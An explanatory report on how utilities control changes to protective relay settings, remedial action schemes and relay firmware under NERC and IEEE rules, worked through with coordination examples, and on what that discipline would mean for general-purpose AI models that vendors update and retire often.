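# Change control for grid protection settings and for frequently updated AI models

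## Protection settings, general-purpose AI models and the authority at issue

Electric grids contain thousands of protective relays, devices that automatically disconnect damaged equipment in a fraction of a second. Each relay follows settings that an engineer chose. Utilities protect those settings with change control, the rules by which someone proposes a change and others study, review, test, approve and record it, and reverse it if necessary.

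By contrast, vendors update, replace and retire general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about once a year, often with only a few months' notice. Utilities already use several kinds of AI in and around the control room, mostly to forecast and advise. If a utility let a general-purpose model operate equipment by itself, the model would have the authority that engineers already give a relay, meaning permission to act on the grid without a person approving each action.

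### Faults, relays and settings

A fault is an unintended path for current, usually a short circuit. It can occur when lightning flashes over an insulator, a tree touches a line, or a cable's insulation fails. The current can then rise to many times its normal value, heating and straining everything it passes through and lowering the voltage for miles around. If the fault lasts too long, nearby generators can fall out of step with the rest of the grid. Opening the circuit breakers (switches that can interrupt such a large current) at the ends of the faulted line stops the current.

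A protective relay measures current and voltage, compares them with stored values, and sends a trip signal to open the breaker when they meet a set condition. The relay settings are those stored values and the logic equations that combine them. On a 138 kV line, the relay commonly divides voltage by current to get an impedance, which is roughly proportional to the distance to the fault. With a typical pair of settings, the relay trips the breaker at once for a fault in the first 80% of the line, but waits a third to half a second for a fault just past the far end so that the next line's relay can act first.

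Engineers call this coordination: choosing settings so that the device nearest the fault trips first and the others wait. The arithmetic is easiest to follow for an overcurrent relay, a simpler type that trips faster the larger the current. One standard curve, which IEEE publishes under the name "very inverse", gives the tripping time in seconds as

t = D × (19.61 / (M² − 1) + 0.491)

where M is the fault current divided by the relay's pickup current (the level at which it starts timing) and D is a multiplier that the engineer picks. Put two such relays in series on a line. The downstream relay has a pickup of 400 A and D = 0.5; the upstream relay has 600 A and D = 0.7. For a 4,000 A fault beyond them both, the downstream relay trips after 0.34 seconds and the upstream one would trip after 0.66. The gap of about 0.3 seconds is a usual margin, and it gives the downstream breaker time to finish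 opening.

Now suppose a new power plant nearby raises the fault current to 8,000 A. The times fall to 0.27 and 0.42 seconds, and the gap shrinks to 0.15 seconds. Although neither relay has been changed, both breakers may open, and customers between them would lose power because of a fault outside their section. Utilities therefore restudy a setting, repeating the analysis that justified it, when the system around it changes as well as when the setting does.

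An unwanted upstream trip of this sort is a misoperation. The term covers a protection system that fails to trip when it should, trips too slowly, or trips when it should not. A more sensitive relay misses fewer faults but also trips more often when it should not, so an engineer cannot err on the side of caution simply by making every relay more sensitive or less sensitive.

A remedial action scheme (RAS) is automatic logic that covers a wider area than one line. It detects a predefined condition on the grid and takes a preset action. For example, if one of the two lines leaving a power plant opens while the plant is producing more than 800 MW, the scheme trips one generator before the remaining line overloads.

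Utilities let protection relays act alone because an operator would be too slow. Relay and breaker together usually clear a fault on a transmission line within about a tenth of a second, before an operator could read the alarm. Utilities trust the relay to act correctly because its job is narrow and the same measurements and settings give the same result. An engineer can calculate that result beforehand, and a technician can inject test currents to see whether the relay matches the calculation. Other relays provide backup if it fails. The relay will also behave next year as it does today unless someone changes its settings or firmware, or the network changes around it.

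### The general-purpose model as a product

A general-purpose model is a neural network that its developer has trained on a very large body of text and other data, so that it can attempt almost any task a user describes in words. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, explains that developers do the expensive training first, and customers such as utilities then adapt and deploy the model with little effort. The report presents utilities' reduced need for their own AI experts as a benefit, but it also makes them dependent on outside staff who know the model better than they do.

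Each request passes through every part of the system the utility deploys. The utility's software assembles a text from its standing instructions (the prompt), the latest grid readings, and a list of tools, which are functions the model can call, such as running a power-flow calculation or closing a particular switch. It sends this text to the vendor through an interface on the internet. The vendor's serving software breaks the text into numbered fragments and uses the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Safeguards, which are often smaller models or filters, screen the inputs and outputs. The utility receives text, sometimes in the form of a tool call, and its own software carries out the call, holds it for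 a person to review, or rejects it.

The authority lies in that last step. A model by itself only produces output, and whether a switch moves depends on the permissions the utility has written into the program that reads the output. Authority therefore belongs to the whole deployed configuration, not just the model's weights. That configuration consists of the model version and its prompts, tools, safeguards, serving software and permissions.

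The utility and the vendor each control some of those parts. The utility writes the prompts, chooses the tools and sets the permissions. The vendor holds the weights, the serving software and usually most of the safeguards. A model version is one fixed set of weights, which vendors usually sell under a dated name, or snapshot. Many vendors also offer an alias, a name that they can point to a different version. If a utility calls an alias, its results can change even though it has altered nothing, much like the situation of the owner of the two relays after the power plant arrived.

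A utility can avoid part of this problem by running a model on its own machines. Choi's *Control Room of the Future*, for example, presents a tool that uses an on-premise model to help operators deal with control-room alarms. A utility that holds the weights can keep using the model after the vendor retires it. However, it has to serve and secure the model itself, and it can choose only among models whose developers release the weights.

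A narrow forecasting model differs from a general-purpose one, although utilities and regulators call both AI. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, defines narrow AI as AI for specific tasks. Both uses that ERCOT lists as current fit the definition. One tool forecasts state of charge and the demand of large flexible loads, and the other flags unusual movements in market prices. A utility that trains a load forecaster on its own records gets a forecast for each hour and can compare it with the actual load a day later. It can plot the error, retrain when the error grows, and keep the old model for as long as it likes. A general-purpose model has no single error to plot. Its answers are free text on any subject, the same request can produce two different answers, and its training data belong to the vendor.

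Some systems fall in between. POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports on the "grid foundation models" of Hendrik Hamann, chief AI scientist for innovation, science and security at Brookhaven National Laboratory. His teams trained them on voltages, power and frequency instead of text, and he claims that they can speed up some interconnection studies as much as a thousandfold. These models are broad but stay within one subject, and a physics-based calculation can check their answers. Change control is harder for commercial models that were never built for the grid.

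### What system operators use AI for, and with how much authority

In 2024 the industry's position was cautious. In a white paper published that November and informed by an industry survey, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's mandatory reliability standards, held that the human operator should have the final say. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on the experiments of the largest US grid operator, warned that the technology would take time to reach its potential. System operators in other countries were at a similar stage. ISON's *AI in Power Systems* (2024) describes custom assistants that help employees with corporate policies and desk procedures, while automated decision support was still at the scoping-research stage.

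Deployments have multiplied since then, but most of the documented ones only give advice. ERCOT's 2025 paper lists what large language models (general-purpose models that work mainly in text) lack for critical work: enough training data from the power industry, safety guardrails, and adaptation to physical principles. ERCOT considers them promising as supportive tools under expert oversight. In May 2026 Air Space Intelligence (2026) announced a collaboration with National Grid, a large utility in New York and Massachusetts, in which its software generates and compares planning scenarios "autonomously" and produces recommendations for planners and operators. The first uses are siting new energy resources, planning for extreme weather, and mapping outages. The announcement is a vendor's press release, so it is better evidence of the product's intended role than of its performance.

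Research is moving closer to grid operations. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes tests that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is planning with Amazon Web Services. The tools to be tested combine language models with explicit knowledge of physics, partly because language models make errors on their own. The scenarios include choosing power shutoffs during wildfires, a highly consequential decision, but a PNNL researcher says the aim is to augment human oversight. POWER Magazine notes that the US Department of Energy has also funded a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" at the Electric Power Research Institute. "Agentic" usually describes software that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, but this research award is not evidence that a utility has given such software any authority.

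Other uses are more ordinary. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) finds that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working on machine learning for interconnection planning.

RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* seems to go further. It reports that grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, and isolating a fault is an action. But purpose-built software has isolated faults on local distribution lines for years, and its use tells us little about general-purpose models. RAND's more interesting result comes from thousands of simulations of a working grid. As researchers increased the number of operators with AI, the whole grid's performance began to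 decline because operators without AI struggled to respond to actions they did not expect. A utility could check its own model thoroughly and still miss such an effect.

Regulators also do not know the full extent of utilities' AI use. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), a legal note for power generators, found that as of August 2026 no state utility commission had issued guidance on AI in utility operations, and only Arizona had opened a formal examination. New York followed on September 17 with an order that requires the state's utilities to report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the order defines an AI system as one that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", so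 the utilities' reports should include any system that does more than advise. Connecticut's attorney general has petitioned for a similar inquiry, which would cover the level of human oversight, because utilities there use AI but the extent is not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards, its mandatory cybersecurity rules, require change management for systems with access to the computers that run the bulk grid. The Mondaq legal note also warns that this requirement may be hard to meet when AI models are updated often or run with little human oversight.

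### The example: switching capacitor banks

In a hypothetical example, a utility runs a 138 kV network and wants to keep the voltage at every substation between 95% and 105% of nominal, or 131.1 to 144.9 kV. Voltage sags when demand is heavy. The utility can raise the voltage in an area by connecting a capacitor bank, a large rack of capacitors that supplies reactive power (the part of the power flow that supports voltage and does no net work). When demand falls, the utility disconnects the bank to keep the voltage from climbing too high.

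In the example, every few minutes a general-purpose model receives the voltages, the status of each bank, the load forecast and the list of lines out of service. It proposes which banks to switch, and an operator approves or refuses. After some months of good proposals, the utility considers letting the software switch the banks without anyone approving each proposal.

Switching in a bank raises the voltage by a fraction roughly equal to the bank's size divided by the substation's short-circuit strength, which measures how stiffly the network holds its voltage there. A 30 Mvar bank at a substation with a strength of 1,500 MVA raises the voltage by about 2%, or 2.8 kV, which is harmless if the voltage starts at 140 kV. With a major line out of service, the strength might fall to 750 MVA, and the same bank would then add about 5.5 kV and push the voltage past the upper limit. A switching proposal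 can therefore become wrong from one day to the next, and a model that overlooks such a line in the outage list will make the wrong proposal.

Capacitor switching is a good test because simple controllers already have the authority to switch banks, on voltage thresholds or by the clock, without anyone approving each operation. A general-purpose model might do better because it can use information that a threshold controller cannot, such as a maintenance crew's note that a switch is sticking. However, an engineer cannot write down everything the model will do, as they can for a threshold controller. Speed is also a much weaker reason to skip approval than it is for a relay, since an operator normally has minutes to approve a switching operation. Most mistakes are reversible, but a bank that has just opened holds a charge and typically cannot close again for several minutes, which could matter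 a good deal on an evening when the grid is stressed.

No utility is publicly known to have given a general-purpose model this authority, but utilities have had to disclose so little that this is weak evidence that none has. An expert quoted by Wilden thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Still, the public record up to late 2026 suggests that utilities use these models for advice and do not yet let them execute the changes they propose.

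The example raises two questions. Can a utility apply the same discipline to such a model as to a relay, when it cannot calculate the model's output beforehand and does not control all of its parts? And if the utility has allowed one version to switch the banks by itself after months of good proposals, does that permission still hold when the vendor replaces that version? A utility could answer yes to the first question and still have no good answer to the second, because those proposals came from a version that is no longer running.

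## How a change to relay settings or control logic is studied and put into service

The owner of a relay on the North American transmission grid chooses its settings. Regulators don't approve individual settings, but NERC standard PRC-027-1, *Coordination of Protection Systems for Performance During Faults*, requires the owner to have a process for developing settings and to use it every time. The standard applies to the owners of transmission lines and generators, and to distribution companies that own relays for detecting faults on the Bulk Electric System (roughly all equipment at 100 kV and above, apart from local distribution). Changes to remedial action schemes go through a stricter review under another NERC standard, PRC-012-2, which requires an outside body to approve the change.

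PRC-027-1 took effect in the United States on April 1, 2021. *A Systematic Approach to Meet NERC PRC-027-1 Requirements* (Patel, Paraiso and colleagues, 2022) describes how a small utility, the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, prepared for it. The district runs about 300 miles of 230 kV line to power the pumps on its Colorado River Aqueduct. Generally, a single engineer looked after the settings. Paper calculations were kept in binders at headquarters, electronic ones usually stayed in that engineer's own files, and a good deal of knowledge was lost when experienced staff retired. The paper also claims that many utilities lack mature processes. That claim deserves some caution because three of the paper's five authors work for Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, which makes relays and sells engineering services. The district's account of its own record-keeping is more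 persuasive, since it had no reason to make itself look bad.

### From a request to a proposed setting

In a hypothetical example, Utility A owns a relay on a 138 kV line, and a new factory connects at the far end. If there is a short circuit inside the factory, the factory's own relay trips after a fixed delay of 0.25 seconds. Utility A's relay trips in about 0.30 seconds for the same fault, so the other customers on the line may lose power too. An engineer at Utility A asks to slow Utility A's relay down. The next relay upstream belongs to a neighbour, Utility B.

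Requests also come from investigations. Giffin (2024) explains in *Protection System Standards*, a presentation for utilities in Texas, that an owner has 120 days after a breaker operates to find out whether its protection system misoperated. Once the owner identifies a cause, it has 60 days to write a corrective action plan, which may include new settings.

A change goes through the same steps wherever the request came from. PRC-027-1 has three requirements. R1 lists what the owner's process must contain, R2 covers periodic restudy, and R3 requires the owner to follow the process.

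| Step | Rule in PRC-027-1 | Left to utility practice |
|---|---|---|
| Update the short-circuit model | Part 1.1: review the model data and update them | Where to keep the model and who may edit it |
| Calculate the settings | R1: relays must operate in the intended sequence | The technical criteria, including the minimum margin |
| Review the settings | Part 1.2: some review of the developed settings | Who or what does the review |
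| Send them to owners of joined facilities | Part 1.3.1: provide the proposed settings. Part 1.3.2: the recipient must reply | Format and deadline |
| Resolve objections | Part 1.3.3: verify that issues have been addressed before implementation | Whether to fix, postpone or accept each issue |
| Load, test and commission | Part 1.3.4: tell the other owners if unforeseen circumstances alter the settings | Everything else |
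| File the record | R3: use the process, with dated evidence back to the last audit | What the record contains beyond that evidence |

NERC rates a violation as moderate if an owner's process omits either the model update or the settings review, and as high if it omits both. Omitting the exchange with neighbours is severe, the same grade as having no process at all. That ranking makes sense, because a careful engineer can catch many mistakes in their own calculations but cannot know that another company has changed its relay settings without being told.

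The work starts with the short-circuit model, a computer representation of the network in which every generator, line and transformer has an impedance. The engineer simulates a fault, and the software calculates the current that each relay would measure. If an impedance is wrong, the calculated currents and any settings that depend on them will be wrong too. For the factory, the engineer adds the new connection to the model and checks the data for the surrounding network against station diagrams, equipment nameplates and test reports.

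Patel and colleagues have seen planning and protection groups in the same company maintain different versions of the short-circuit model, and engineers start fault cases from a model that was not in its normal state. They recommend keeping one approved copy in a secure directory, with a check-out procedure and a log that records the engineer's name, the date and a description of each revision. PRC-027-1 requires only that the owner review and update the model data.

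Next, the engineer pairs each relay with its backup. Here, Utility A's relay backs up the factory's, and Utility B's backs up Utility A's. The engineer then tests each pair against faults of various types and locations, with different equipment out of service. Four types of fault at five locations, each tested under normal conditions and under three possible outages, make 80 cases for a single pair.

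The engineer chooses the conditions that make coordination hardest. Some schemes compare the currents at both ends of a line and clear a fault almost at once. The study assumes these are out of service, because they would hide a backup relay that trips too soon. The engineer also removes sources of current between the two relays, because they feed extra current through the downstream relay only, which makes it trip sooner and widens the gap between the two trip times. The usual method keeps the breakers in the model in the same positions throughout each case. A more laborious method opens them in sequence, as they would open during a real fault, and recalculates the currents each time.

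PRC-027-1 sets no minimum time gap between a relay and its backup. NERC considers a single criterion impractical because networks, relay technology and owners' experience differ. Patel and colleagues put the usual minimum at 0.20 to 0.50 seconds for digital relays and a breaker that takes five cycles (0.08 seconds) to interrupt the current. This gap allows for the breaker's opening time, the relays' tolerances and setting errors. They suggest treating a gap of 0.40 seconds or more as needing no attention, 0.20 to 0.40 as marginal, and anything less as carrying a high risk of misoperation.

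### The neighbour's unchanged relay

Both utilities in the example use a curve that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes under the name "standard inverse". The tripping time in seconds is

t = TMS × 0.14 / ((I/Is)^0.02 − 1)

where I is the fault current, Is is the pickup current, and TMS is the time multiplier setting, which does the same job as D in the IEEE formula. Utility A's relay has a pickup of 400 A and a TMS of 0.10. A 4,000 A fault is ten times the pickup, and the relay trips in 0.10 × 0.14 / (10^0.02 − 1) = 0.30 seconds. Utility B's relay has a pickup of 600 A and a TMS of 0.20, so the same fault is only 6.67 times its pickup, and it would trip in 0.72 seconds. The margin is a little over 0.4 seconds.

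Utility A's engineer doubles the TMS to 0.20. The relay now trips in 0.59 seconds, 0.34 seconds after the factory's relay, which is more than the usual margin of 0.3 seconds. But the margin to Utility B's relay, whose settings have not changed, has fallen to 0.13 seconds. Utility A's breaker needs 0.08 seconds of that to interrupt the current, which leaves only about 0.05 seconds to cover errors. A fault on Utility A's line could trip both breakers and cut off Utility B's customers as well.

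A reviewer inside Utility A may miss this. Under part 1.2, the review can be a colleague's check, an automated checking program or the owner's own procedure. The new setting will pass a review that covers only Utility A's relays, and a review that also covers Utility B's relay depends on what Utility A believes that relay's settings are. The water district had good relations with its two neighbours, but Patel and colleagues report that it often lacked up-to-date information from them because the companies had no formal agreement to share it.

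Under parts 1.3.1 and 1.3.2 of PRC-027-1, Utility A sends the proposed settings to Utility B, which must either identify a coordination issue or affirm that it found none, so Utility A cannot treat silence as consent. The standard gives Utility B no deadline, and part 1.3.3 requires Utility A to verify that any issue has been addressed before it puts the settings into service. A slow response from Utility B can therefore delay the change. If one protection group coordinates settings for several entities in the same company, internal documents are enough to show that the exchange took place.

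Utility B objects, and the two engineers look for a remedy. If Utility B raises its own TMS from 0.20 to 0.25, its relay will trip in 0.91 seconds and the margin will return to just over 0.3 seconds. However, a fault that Utility A's relay fails to clear will last almost 0.2 seconds longer. Utility B must also check the next relay upstream, which may need more delay too. The changes can continue upstream, relay by relay, until one has enough margin to absorb the added delay. If no relay does, the factory could install a faster relay, and Utility A would then need little or no extra delay.

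Suppose that Utility B does have room and agrees to 0.25. Both utilities now have new settings to review. In *Documenting Protection System Coordination Studies & Other PRC-027 Tips*, Bracy, a compliance engineer, recommends a further review to confirm that the negotiation has introduced no errors. He also suggests a checklist that shows who completed each milestone and when. Both are his advice, not part of the rule.

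### Loading, testing and filing

PRC-027-1 contains no instructions for putting an approved setting into the relay. Practice varies, but the usual sequence begins when the engineer issues a settings file with a revision number. A technician arranges an outage or isolates the relay's trip circuit so that the test cannot accidentally open the breaker, and saves a copy of the existing settings in case the utility has to restore them. The technician then loads the new file, reads the settings back from the relay, and compares them with the file.

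A matching file confirms only that the relay holds the intended settings, so the technician injects a test current to check that the relay acts on them correctly. The relay measures the line through a current transformer, which scales the current down. With a ratio of 160 to 1, a 4,000 A fault reaches the relay as 25 A. When the technician injects 25 A, the relay should trip in 0.59 seconds, within the manufacturer's tolerance. A time of 0.30 seconds would mean the old setting is still active. The technician also confirms that the trip signal reaches the breaker and opens it. Once the line is back in service, the relay's measurements of ordinary load current show whether any wires are reversed or misplaced.

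The order of work matters when two companies are involved. If Utility A loads its slower setting first, the margin stays at 0.13 seconds until Utility B's technician visits the other substation, which could be days later. If Utility B goes first, the margin widens to about 0.6 seconds until Utility A loads its setting. A fault that Utility A's relay fails to clear would last longer in the meantime, but the two relays remain coordinated.

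Finally, the utility files the approved calculation, Utility B's reply, the test results and the settings as the technician left them. It also enters the new settings in the short-circuit model so that the next study uses the relay's actual settings. The filed record is the relay's baseline, the approved state against which the utility can detect later changes. It should include the relay's firmware version, since a manufacturer's update can change how the relay acts on the same settings. Patel and colleagues report that the water district now tracks the reason for each change as well as the change itself. An engineer who knows that the 0.20 was chosen because of the factory can reconsider it when the factory closes, even years later.

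### Restudy when nobody has changed a setting

Requirement R2 covers settings that have stayed the same while the network around them has changed. The owner has three options. It can perform a coordination study at least once every six calendar years. It can instead compare the present fault current with a recorded baseline at least as often, and perform the study if the current at a bus (the point in a substation where lines meet) has changed by 15% or more. Or it can combine the two, for example by studying everything above 300 kV every six years and using the comparison for the rest.

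In NERC's example of the second option, an owner records a baseline fault current of 10,000 A at a bus. On March 1, 2024, it finds that the current has risen 12.5% to 11,250 A, so the owner does not have to do a study. The next comparison is due by December 31, 2030. By then the current has reached 11,500 A, 15% above the baseline, so the owner must complete a coordination study by that same date. The new baseline is then 11,500 A.

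The 10,000 A baseline stays in place after the first comparison because the owner has not restudied the settings. If each comparison reset the baseline, the current could rise by 12.5% every time and never trigger a study. It would go from 10,000 A to 11,250 A, then 12,656 A, then 14,238 A, an increase of 42% over three comparisons. If the owner chooses to restudy the settings at 11,250 A, it may use that figure as its new baseline, because an engineer has confirmed that the settings still work at that current.

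NERC chose 15% because the margins engineers generally accept can absorb smaller changes. In the factory example, with the settings that the two utilities agreed, a 15% rise from 4,000 to 4,600 A shortens the margin from 0.31 to 0.28 seconds, a loss the breakers would tolerate. Doubling the current to 8,000 A would leave 0.20 seconds, at the edge of the high-risk class. The six years are a compromise between the work that studies require and the risk from gradual changes.

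Both limits are coarse. The comparison in the example is due six years and ten months after the previous one, and a large increase could go unnoticed for most of that time. In practice, a new power plant brings its own relays, whose settings have to go through R1, so the neighbours will usually find out. R2 is meant to catch increases that accumulate slowly, which are harder to notice. Owners also typically calculate the fault current with all generators running and every line in service, so the comparison can miss a large change at a bus that appears only when an important line is out.

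R2 covers only protection functions for which fault current affects coordination, such as overcurrent relays. It mostly excludes distance relays, which divide voltage by current to calculate impedance, because a stronger source does not change the impedance of the line. R2 does cover a distance relay if the engineer had to allow for current from a third source, or for magnetic coupling with a parallel line, when choosing how far along the line the relay should detect faults. R2 excludes differential relays, which compare the current entering and leaving the equipment, because they do not need to be coordinated with neighbouring relays.

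### Review of a remedial action scheme

A remedial action scheme needs outside approval before it goes into service. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the text of PRC-012-2, describes a scheme much like the earlier one for a power plant with two lines. Later a utility taps one of the lines to serve more customers, which creates three sections that can fail, and the scheme needs additional inputs and new logic. Because this is a functional modification, the owner has to submit it for review.

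The Reliability Coordinator, the organisation that oversees grid security over a wide area, reviews the scheme. The owner sends it drawings, a description of the conditions the scheme detects and the action it takes, the design studies and a test plan. For a modification, only the proposed changes need review, though the owner must also summarise what the existing scheme does. The coordinator has four full calendar months to reply, unless the two agree on another schedule. If the coordinator identifies a reliability issue, the owner must resolve it and obtain the coordinator's approval before using the scheme. A scheme that crosses into another coordinator's area needs approval from both coordinators. Retiring a scheme requires the same review, and the owner must justify why the grid no longer needs it.

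NERC gave this job to the coordinator partly because it has the widest view and can see how one scheme might interfere with another. The coordinator is also less likely to have a business interest in the outcome. NERC recommends a panel with experience in planning, operations, protection and telecommunications.

Much of the review concerns how the scheme could fail. A single faulty component might make it act when it should not, for instance by tripping a generator while both lines are healthy. The owner must show that the grid would then remain stable, without cascading outages, overloaded equipment or voltages outside their limits. The owner must also show that the grid would still meet its performance requirements if a single component failed when the scheme was needed. The coordinator can exempt a scheme from both tests by designating it "limited impact", but only if neither a false operation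 nor a failure to operate could contribute to cascading or instability on the wider grid.

Approval does not end the oversight:

| Responsible party | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Planning Coordinator | Evaluate whether the scheme still solves its problem and avoids conflicts with other schemes | At least every five full calendar years |
| Owner | Analyse an operation, or a failure to operate | Within 120 full calendar days |
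| Owner | Submit a corrective action plan for a deficiency | Within six full calendar months |
| Owner | Perform a functional test | At least every six full calendar years, or twelve for limited impact |
| Reliability Coordinator | Update its database of schemes | At least every twelve full calendar months |

The Planning Coordinator, which studies the future grid, has to repeat its evaluation even if the scheme has never operated and nobody has changed it. For relay settings, an owner that compares fault current with a baseline can go much longer without a full study, as long as the two differ by less than 15%.

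Some changes do not count as functional modifications and need no new review. An owner can correct an error in the logic, replace an old relay with a digital one that performs only the same functions, or change a threshold if the rest of the scheme stays the same. In one of NERC's examples, an evaluation finds that a scheme should arm when the flow on two lines exceeds 450 MW instead of 500, and the owner may make the change without approval. This seems reasonable for a small adjustment that a study has already recommended. But the exclusion's wording sets no limit on how far a threshold can move, so an owner could change it substantially without asking the Reliability Coordinator. The next check would be the five-year evaluation. By contrast, adding a single input to the logic requires a new review, however little it alters the outcome.

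PRC-012-2 is still the current version. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, approved it in *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017). *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a presentation from the body that monitors compliance in Texas, gives its effective date as January 1, 2021. The presentation also lists standards due to take effect later, and none of them replaces PRC-012-2 or PRC-027-1. The August 2026 draft of NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* names nine projects that NERC intends to finish before it changes its drafting process in 2027, and none is a revision of either standard.

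Under the rule, the first five-year evaluations of existing schemes were due by January 1, 2026. Owners have until January 1, 2027 to complete the first functional tests, or until January 1, 2033 for limited-impact schemes. PRC-012-2 now also covers owners of smaller solar, wind and battery plants (20 MVA or more, connected at 60 kV or above) that form part of a scheme, according to a FERC notice in the Federal Register (2025). FERC expects the paperwork to take each of these owners about 40 hours a year.

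### Emergency changes, accepted overlaps and setting groups

Utilities sometimes have to change settings before they can consult their neighbours. Suppose that Utility A's relay fails during a storm and the only spare is a different model. An engineer converts the settings that night, and a technician installs the relay so that the line can return to service. Part 1.3.4 allows for this when an owner revises settings because of unforeseen circumstances during commissioning, a misoperation investigation, maintenance or an emergency replacement. NERC accepts that the owner will tell its neighbours afterwards.

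The exception only changes when neighbouring utilities are told, and does not waive the internal review of the settings. PRC-027-1 sets no deadline for the notice, so until it arrives, Utility B's engineers may be calculating margins from settings that are no longer in use. Part 1.3.4 requires only the communication, but a prudent utility would treat the emergency setting as temporary and put it through the full study afterwards.

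Owners can also agree to implement a change without fixing a coordination issue first. Part 1.3.3 requires them to address each issue before implementation, but NERC does not interpret this as requiring a fix. The two owners may judge the risk acceptable, postpone the remedy because it needs new equipment that was not in the original project, or conclude that their different approaches to protection cause no real conflict. For example, Utility A and Utility B might accept a margin of 0.13 seconds if it arises only during a rare double outage, when an extra trip would disconnect few customers.

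Accepting an overlap can be sound engineering, because the usual remedy is a slower relay, which lets faults last longer. But it depends on someone remembering the conditions that made the risk acceptable. Giffin recommends that the owners document their communications and acknowledgements. Without that record, a later engineer cannot tell whether an overlap was accepted or missed.

Setting groups are a different kind of exception, because the relay changes its own settings and nobody reviews the change when it happens. A digital relay can store several complete sets of settings and switch between them on an operator's command or a signal such as the position of a breaker. The utility studies the settings beforehand for each condition it expects.

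Suppose that taking a major line out for maintenance reduces the fault current on Utility A's line from 4,000 A to 1,800 A. With the agreed TMS of 0.20, Utility A's relay would then take 0.92 seconds to trip instead of 0.59. The engineer prepares a second settings group with a TMS of 0.13, which brings the time at 1,800 A back to 0.60 seconds. The factory's relay still trips first, because its delay is fixed at 0.25 seconds, and Utility B's trips last, at 1.58 seconds. When the major line opens, Utility A's relay switches to the second group. No one needs to call Utility B, because it has already seen both groups.

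PRC-027-1 has no separate rule for setting groups. The natural reading is that the owner must develop the settings in each group through its R1 process. The condition that selects the group deserves as much attention as the settings themselves. If the major line returns to service but a faulty contact keeps the relay in the second group, the relay will trip in 0.39 seconds for a 4,000 A fault. That is only 0.14 seconds after the factory's relay, less than half the margin Utility A intended, even though both utilities had reviewed every setting in the relay. The technician therefore has to test the switching in both directions, as well as the trip times in each group.

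Advance study also covers only the conditions that somebody thought of. If a storm takes out two lines and the engineer prepared settings only for the loss of one, the relay has no third settings group to select. It continues with whichever group is active, and an operator must decide whether to leave the protected line in service, ask for an emergency setting or open the line by hand.

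## How manufacturers' firmware updates are controlled

Firmware is the program inside a relay. The manufacturer writes it, and the utility normally cannot read or edit it. In the factory example, Utility A chose the settings, and the manufacturer's firmware samples the current many times per cycle, filters out distortion, works out the size of the current and calculates how long to wait before tripping.

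Suppose a faulty firmware release calculates the current 20% too low. Utility A's relay then treats a 4,000 A fault as 3,200 A and trips in 0.66 seconds instead of 0.59. The margin to Utility B's relay shrinks from 0.31 to 0.25 seconds, although both settings files still match what the utilities approved. Firmware is the closest grid counterpart to an AI model because an outside company changes the code that carries out the utility's instructions, and the utility's study may no longer describe the device afterward.

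PRC-027-1 may not cover a firmware update, because it applies to new and revised settings and an update may not change any. IEEE, a professional association that publishes engineering standards, has advised manufacturers on what to tell their customers about a firmware release. NERC's cybersecurity standards govern how utilities install the release.

### What manufacturers tell utilities about a release

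IEEE (2007) published C37.231-2006, a recommended practice for controlling the firmware of digital protection equipment. Firmware revisions had multiplied since digital relays arrived, and the industry had no standard way of handling them. The table of contents of a late draft, IEEE's *Microprocessor-Based Protection Equipment Firmware Control* (2006), lists as basic information the device's model, order code and serial number, the firmware version, the documentation version and the nature of the change. The scope of the published text also covers the impact of each change.

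An engineer needs the model and version to identify which of the utility's relays the release concerns, the nature of the change to tell whether those relays use the affected function, and the impact to help judge how soon the utility must act. According to IEEE's list of its contents, the published practice separates notices that manufacturers send out from information that users can look up on demand. It also has a chapter on users reporting back to manufacturers, who may not learn of a flaw until it trips a line. Two annexes give examples of a severity rating and of a way to classify changes by function. Manufacturers were not required to follow the practice, because it was only a recommendation.

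IEEE reaffirmed the document in March 2012 and made it inactive on March 30, 2023. IEEE does this administratively when a standard goes ten years without a revision, so the change does not reflect a judgment of the document's advice. On December 6, 2023, IEEE approved a replacement project titled *Standard Common Format for Documenting Intelligent Electronic Device (IED) Firmware or Software Changes*. An intelligent electronic device is a relay or another digital device used in protection, automation or control.

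The new standard would require that every change be classified and that manufacturers assess its effect on the device's performance, functions and reliability. Reliability covers both dependability (the device trips when it should) and security (it does not trip when it should not). The standard would also give users a way to confirm that the firmware and its accompanying information are authentic and unaltered. IEEE still listed the project as active in December 2025, and there has been no public sign of a finished standard since then. IEEE normally allows four years for a project, which would give this one until the end of 2027.

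For now, each manufacturer uses its own format for release notes. GE Vernova, a large relay maker, puts a category letter beside each change. Some entries are precise enough for a utility to see that it can skip the upgrade. For one fix to motor thermal protection, GE Vernova tells users they do not need to act if they have not set that function to depend on voltage or if they already run one of the listed versions.

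Other entries are easier to overlook. One GE Vernova release summary lists a potential misoperation of the overfrequency function, which trips equipment when the grid's frequency rises too high, alongside German language support and a corrected Turkish translation. A common format with an impact assessment for each change would make engineers less likely to miss an item that could open a breaker.

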